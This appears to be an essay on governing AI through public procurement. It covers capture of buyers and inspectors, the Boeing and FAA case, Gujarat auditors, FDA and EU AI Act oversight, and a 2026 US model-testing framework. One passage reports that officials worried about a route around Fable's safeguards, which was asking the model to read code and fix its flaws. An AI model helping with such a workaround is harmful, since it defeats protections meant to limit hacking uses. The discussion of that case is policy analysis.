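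Centralizing purchases gives more power to whoever controls the central office. It probably reduces corruption where that office is more honest and skilled than the local buyers it replaces, as in much of Italy, and increases it where the government favours its friends. Neither Italian study measured whether the drugs were safe, so a central AI buyer could get good prices and still accept weak tests.

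### When the buyer is also the inspector

A public buyer can go easy on a vendor without any lobbying, because it wants the product. Suppose an AI tool would save a hospital group $1 million a year, so a three-month delay for testing would cost it $250,000. If testing has a 10% chance of preventing $4 million of harm, its expected benefit is $400,000. But a manager judged on savings will see the $250,000 in this year's accounts, while the harm may never appear in them.

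GSA has this conflict in several forms. It negotiates the cheap chatbot deals, publicises the savings, runs the USAi platform, and houses FedRAMP. It also charges vendors a 0.75% fee on sales through its main schedule of contracts, so it earns nothing from a product it holds back. NHS England similarly writes safety guidance for note-taking software while telling hospitals to deploy it quickly.

An inspector can come to depend on the company it inspects, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has with Boeing. The FAA lets Boeing employees do some safety checks on its behalf because Boeing has far more engineers who know the aircraft. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, which was then seeking approval of its 737 MAX, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

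The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training airline pilots needed. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Southwest Airlines had also given Boeing a financial reason to play down the new software. According to an investigation by a US House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million for every plane the airline bought if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model. Southwest, a large buyer, had used its contract to get an aircraft that was cheap to introduce. A hospital group could create a similar incentive by asking an AI vendor to guarantee that nurses won't need retraining.

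The comparison with the FAA is limited because the FAA can ground an aircraft for everyone, while an AI buyer can only stop its own use of a product. An AI buyer also needs to rely less on the vendor. It can run a triage model on thousands of test cases without help from the vendor's engineers, whereas crashing an airliner to test it is unsafe. But only the developer knows how it trained the model and what its staff found before release.

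AI failures may also be harder to notice than plane crashes. Two crashes within five months led regulators around the world to ground the 737 MAX. If a triage tool misses one extra emergency a month at each of a hundred hospitals, each hospital may attribute the misses to chance. A central buyer that collected the records could see the pattern, but would then have to admit that it had bought a faulty product.

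### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Separate testing bodies.** Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed in theory that dividing regulatory tasks among several agencies can protect against capture, because each agency has less freedom to do favours. For example, a vendor with a 20% chance of winning over any one tester has a 4% chance of winning over both of two testers, if the testers are independent. If both answer to the same minister, pressure through that minister might be enough to influence both.

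Who pays the testers also matters. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

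Because this experiment was randomised, it is stronger evidence than most of the studies in this section, and it measured a change in the product as well as in the paperwork. It changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A central AI buyer could copy the whole arrangement by charging every vendor a testing fee, choosing the tester itself and repeating a sample of the tests. Ten separate hospitals would find this difficult unless they first set up a common fund.

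A testing body that had to publish its reports would find it harder to approve a product that its own staff distrusted. Publicity has already changed a Microsoft practice that private review had missed. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that the company used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, and Microsoft soon announced that it would stop doing this for the department. Justice Department officials, who had used Microsoft's GCC High for years, learned from the same reporting that the arrangement also covered their system. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020, but acknowledges that its written security plan didn't mention foreign engineers.

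After cancelling its single-vendor cloud contract, the Pentagon in December 2022 chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion. This removed much of the reason to fight over one decision. Having several suppliers should also make it easier to refuse one, as long as agencies can move their work between them. FedRAMP's reviewers could compare Microsoft with Amazon and Google, but agencies that had already moved their email and documents to Microsoft's GCC High could not easily switch.

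**Cooling-off rules** make officials wait before they join a vendor, but the evidence for them is weak. POGO, a group that monitors US government contracting, describes a former official who joined the contractor Booz Allen after almost three years and then became involved in a breach of the rules on contract competitions. The wait did not prevent the breach, but a colleague reported his email to the company's lawyers, and Booz Allen withdrew from the competition.

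The research on job changes also suggests that long bans on everybody would be a mistake. If Barbosa and Straub are right, the chance of a later job makes career officials bargain harder. Public bodies also already struggle to hire people who understand AI. Narrower rules would fit the evidence better. Political appointees and officials with sole authority over large contracts could face the longest waits, and new recruits from a vendor could stay out of decisions about their old employer. Since former officials seem to cost taxpayers most when firms renegotiate, rules could also bar them from negotiating changes to contracts with their old agency.

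## Would a single regulator do better than any buyer?

The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors worked partly because the law already required the factories to be audited. A buyer can pay for an honest test of an AI product, but it can't require every vendor to take one, as a regulator can. Governments might therefore do better to set safety rules by law and let purchasing offices concentrate on buying.

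### Can buyers police vendors they don't understand?

Sanchez-Graells, the procurement law scholar who called Europe's model clauses an empty shell, makes the fullest case against relying on buyers. In *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, he argues that "regulation by contract" needs clear duties to write into the contract, effective ways to enforce them, and staff who can write and enforce such contracts. He thinks British public buyers mostly lack all three.

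Sanchez-Graells's evidence includes a report by Britain's digital regulators, who held two workshops in autumn 2022 with 23 buyers and vendors. Some buyers struggled to recognise that a product contained AI. Vendors complained that competitors quoted whichever performance measure looked best, and not all buyers knew which measure mattered. Vendors also held back technical detail in case a customer used it to rebuild the product. Sanchez-Graells grants that the sample is small, but staff in American cities told Johnson and colleagues much the same.

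He thinks outside audits would help less than they seem to, because the auditors, like the model clauses, would rely on standards that industry largely writes. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also observes that a public buyer would have to discipline both the vendor and the public body that wants to use the product, which is often the buyer itself. This is his strongest point, because more expertise would not solve the problem. For example, a hospital under orders to deploy note-taking software "at pace" is badly placed to halt its own deployment.

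He proposes a law with minimum requirements for all public-sector AI and an independent authority to enforce them. At first the authority would have to approve every public-sector project to develop, buy or use AI. Later it could exempt categories of well-understood uses, and public bodies that had proved they could manage alone.

The early workload would be heavy. The 178 NHS organisations in the earlier study reported 14,747 digital tools. Spending five days on each would take about 335 people a year, for the health service alone. That overstates the task, since many of those tools contain no AI and many trusts use the same products. The authority would also have to recruit scarce specialists. The British civil service had close to 4,000 vacancies for data and technology staff when he wrote. But 30 specialists in one office would probably achieve more than 30 spread among 124 hospital trusts.

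The authority would have less reach than a full regulator. It would bind public bodies but not vendors, so a vendor could still sell a triage tool that the authority had rejected to private hospitals.

### When the buyer writes the rules for itself

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised GSA's neutrality clause, objects to regulation by contract for other reasons. Her *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) examines the deal that OpenAI made with the Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal. The two sides negotiated it in a few days. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted new wording on social media, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws".

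Tillipman finds two weaknesses in that wording. The government decides in the moment what the law allows, and "intentionally" may not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. If OpenAI disagreed, it would have little recourse. Under ordinary federal contracts, a contractor usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Press reports suggest that the military AI deals are "other transactions", agreements outside the main purchasing rules in which the parties negotiate even the procedure for disputes. If OpenAI quit, it would withdraw its product but would not undo what the government had already done with it.

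OpenAI can also enforce limits technically, because it runs the model in its own cloud and controls the filters. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection available, since a filter can block a use before it happens. But Hegseth's January memo told officials to prefer models without such constraints.

Her examples all concern limits on the government, and a contract is a poor tool for those because the government also interprets the terms that restrain it. A cap on missed emergencies restrains the vendor, and the hospital has good reason to enforce it. Her other objections apply to limits on vendors as well as on the government. Contracts bind only those who sign them, and the public has no vote on them and often can't read them. Tillipman's *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that Pentagon officials are gaining power to waive rules while the purchasing workforce that should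 exercise that power shrinks.

### Reasons to use contracts anyway

Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese note in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021) that governments get many of their AI tools from contractors, so contracts already govern those tools, well or badly, while legislatures debate. Officials can use these contracts to demand information that a vendor would otherwise withhold as a trade secret. This doesn't answer Sanchez-Graells's point about expertise, but it does mean that the alternative to a weak clause may be no rule at all.

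Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), share much of the sceptics' worry but draw a different lesson. When an agency buys a machine-learning system, it also adopts the designer's choices about what to predict and which errors matter most. In the triage example, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for one fewer missed emergency, and that is a policy decision even if a vendor's engineer makes it. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make such choices openly, giving reasons and drawing on outside expertise, as they would when writing a regulation. GSA came close to this by publishing drafts of its contract terms, but it kept its tests secret.

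Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put procurement alongside insurance, auditing and investors' checks as ways for markets to reward safer AI. They value an AI investment as

*RAV* = *E(X)* − *λσ(X)*

Here *E(X)* is the expected return, *σ(X)* measures how uncertain it is, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital with a *λ* of 0.5 expects a tool to bring in $1 million, with an uncertainty of $0.8 million. The tool is worth $0.6 million to the hospital. A test that halved the uncertainty would raise that to $0.8 million, so the hospital should pay up to $200,000 for the test even if no law requires it.

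Tomei and colleagues note that *E(X)* covers private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it, and they accept that markets alone can't protect the public. If a missed emergency harms the patient far more than the hospital, for example, the hospital will buy too little testing.

For weapons, purchasing has the advantage of coming earlier. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that a legal review determines whether an army may use a finished weapon, whereas a purchase specification can influence the design.

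| | Rules by contract | Rules by law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Firms that want the buyer's business | Every seller in the jurisdiction whose product fits the legal definition |
| Speed | One memo for the Pentagon's "any lawful use"; six months for GSA's clause | More than six and a half years from the EU's first proposal to its high-risk duties |
| Expertise | From the Pentagon's test teams to a town with one IT manager | Specialist staff, who still depend heavily on the maker's evidence |
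| Legitimacy | Public comment on GSA's drafts; private talks at the Pentagon | Elected lawmakers and courts, unless officials use old powers in secret |
| Sanctions | Lost sales, and a charge of up to 25% of an order under GSA's clause | Large fines, recalls and removal from the market |

### What the US medical device regulator checks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-documented example of a single regulator approving AI products. By mid-2025 its public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows, usually without a clinical trial, that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA staff examine the maker's evidence and can demand more, but they don't normally run the software on patients' records themselves.

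The evidence behind FDA-approved AI devices is often thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviews the public summaries for 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries described a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that the maker had done none. Among the studies, 2.4% were randomised, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women. Some makers may have submitted more evidence than the summaries show, but a hospital choosing a product sees only the summaries.

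*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 devices to recall records. Sixty of the devices (6%) had 182 recalls, mostly because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that better testing beforehand would have caught some of the faults. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products were in more hospitals and had more chances to fail.

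Those figures also count in the FDA's favour. Researchers could calculate a recall rate only because the regulator keeps a public list of products and recalls, while the British government didn't know how many AI triage tools its emergency departments used. A recall also reaches every American hospital that has the device, including those that never tested it.

The FDA also has a partial answer to the problem of updates. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Changes within the plan don't need a new application. A hospital contract could use the same approach, and the hospital could ask the maker for its plan.

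A regulator reviews only the products that come before it. Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without FDA review. The University of Michigan's hospital, one of hundreds that had the model, published a test of it on more than 38,000 stays (Wong et al., 2021). The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan test probably did more to change the product than any purchasing clause or regulator.

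### Europe's rules start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act covers more than medical devices. Its "high-risk" uses include sorting emergency patients, so it would cover the hospital's triage tool. The maker must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and reach and declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't set a number for accuracy, so someone else would still have to write the 5% cap. For most listed uses, the maker assesses its own compliance, though an outside body checks some products, including many medical devices.

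The EU AI Act's penalties are much stronger than a buyer's. A company that breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to follow were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so two similar triage tools could have different deadlines.

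Sanchez-Graells's *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* says public buyers in Europe are for now in the "awkward position of a regulatory gatekeeper". Until the Act's delayed high-risk duties apply, only a contract can bind a supplier to them, so the EU's model clauses are more useful now than they will be afterwards. A hospital that signs a five-year contract this month will still be using the product in 2031. It could require compliance from the first day, or at least make the supplier pay for complying later.

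A United Nations working group reported in May 2025 that states were mostly buying AI without adequate safeguards. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells warns that unchecked systems are piling up across the public sector. He would slow adoption until the rules and the staff are in place. That is the safer course for a benefits-screening system, but delaying a tool that already outperforms the staff it assists also harms people.

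### Washington's licence that is not a licence

The United States has no law like Europe's, but in June 2026 its government took more control over leading models than any buyer had. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework. A classified benchmark would measure how well a model could hack, and the National Security Agency's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Their developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

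The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the gaps in such a scheme: large developers might not join, the definition might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers, a risk that applies to central testing by buyers too.

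On June 12 the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders had no way to check its account because the letter lacked details.

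Access to Anthropic's models returned on July 1. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that a developer that has watched the government switch off a rival's product will not refuse a request. He repeated the charge in Lawfare in October. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, had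 already reached the same conclusion in June.

They are right about the effect, because OpenAI waited for permission as it would under a licence. But a legal licence comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. The government later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement to settle a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. This arrangement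 fits Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates.

The episode shows how much stronger legal power is than purchasing power. The Defense Department's contracts were worth under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas one letter cut off hundreds of millions of users from a product within hours. It is less clear how much the letter improved safety. Bove describes the outcome as a return to the situation before the ban, except that Anthropic promised to cooperate more. A hospital may learn little even from the promised tests, because the order's benchmark measures hacking ability.

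Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the June order a useful framework that the President should have made mandatory. Just Security also published the legal objection that a compulsory permit would need either a new statute or an existing one that the order doesn't invoke.

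### Test once, buy many times

A government can use both a regulator and buyers. One body can test a product, and many buyers can rely on the result.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has vetted vaccines since 1987. It reviews the maker's file, has samples tested and inspects the factory, and UNICEF, which supplies vaccines for close to half the world's young children, buys from the approved list. In 2010 WHO withdrew its approval of Shan5, an Indian five-in-one vaccine, after sediment appeared in some vials. The maker had a UNICEF contract worth about $340 million. UNICEF did not have to prove a breach or run its own laboratory, and WHO did not need the power to fine anybody, because the approval mattered to a company whose large buyer insisted on it.

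The obvious tester for AI in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has a testing agreement with GSA. OpenAI has proposed making it the government's main evaluator of leading models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The proposal would also write several states' laws into federal law and then override the states, leaving nobody to try a different rule. The center had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not make results public or cover every developer.

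Buyers would need to see at least the score, the date and a description of what the tester tried. The certificate should also name the version tested and expire when the system is materially updated.

The buyers must be willing to refuse a product that fails. FedRAMP's reviewers objected to Microsoft's cloud but could not get it refused, because agencies were already using it. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement*, Australia's digital agency built AI standards and model clauses into the online marketplace where officials buy technology, so they see the rules as they shop. The marketplace could also show test results and leave out products that have none.

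Some testing has to stay local, but much less. Suppose a central tester has shown that a triage tool misses about 3% of emergencies across many hospitals. A new hospital then mainly needs to rule out a serious local failure, such as a 15% miss rate caused by an unusual mix of patients. Nineteen emergencies without a miss would rule that out with 95% confidence, whereas the hospital would need 59 to confirm the 5% cap on its own. At the rate of severe injuries in the Dutch trauma data, that is about 600 patients instead of 1,900. A tool that misses 3% would still miss at least one of 19 emergencies 44% of the time, so the hospital should plan to keep counting after the first miss and send its results to the central tester.
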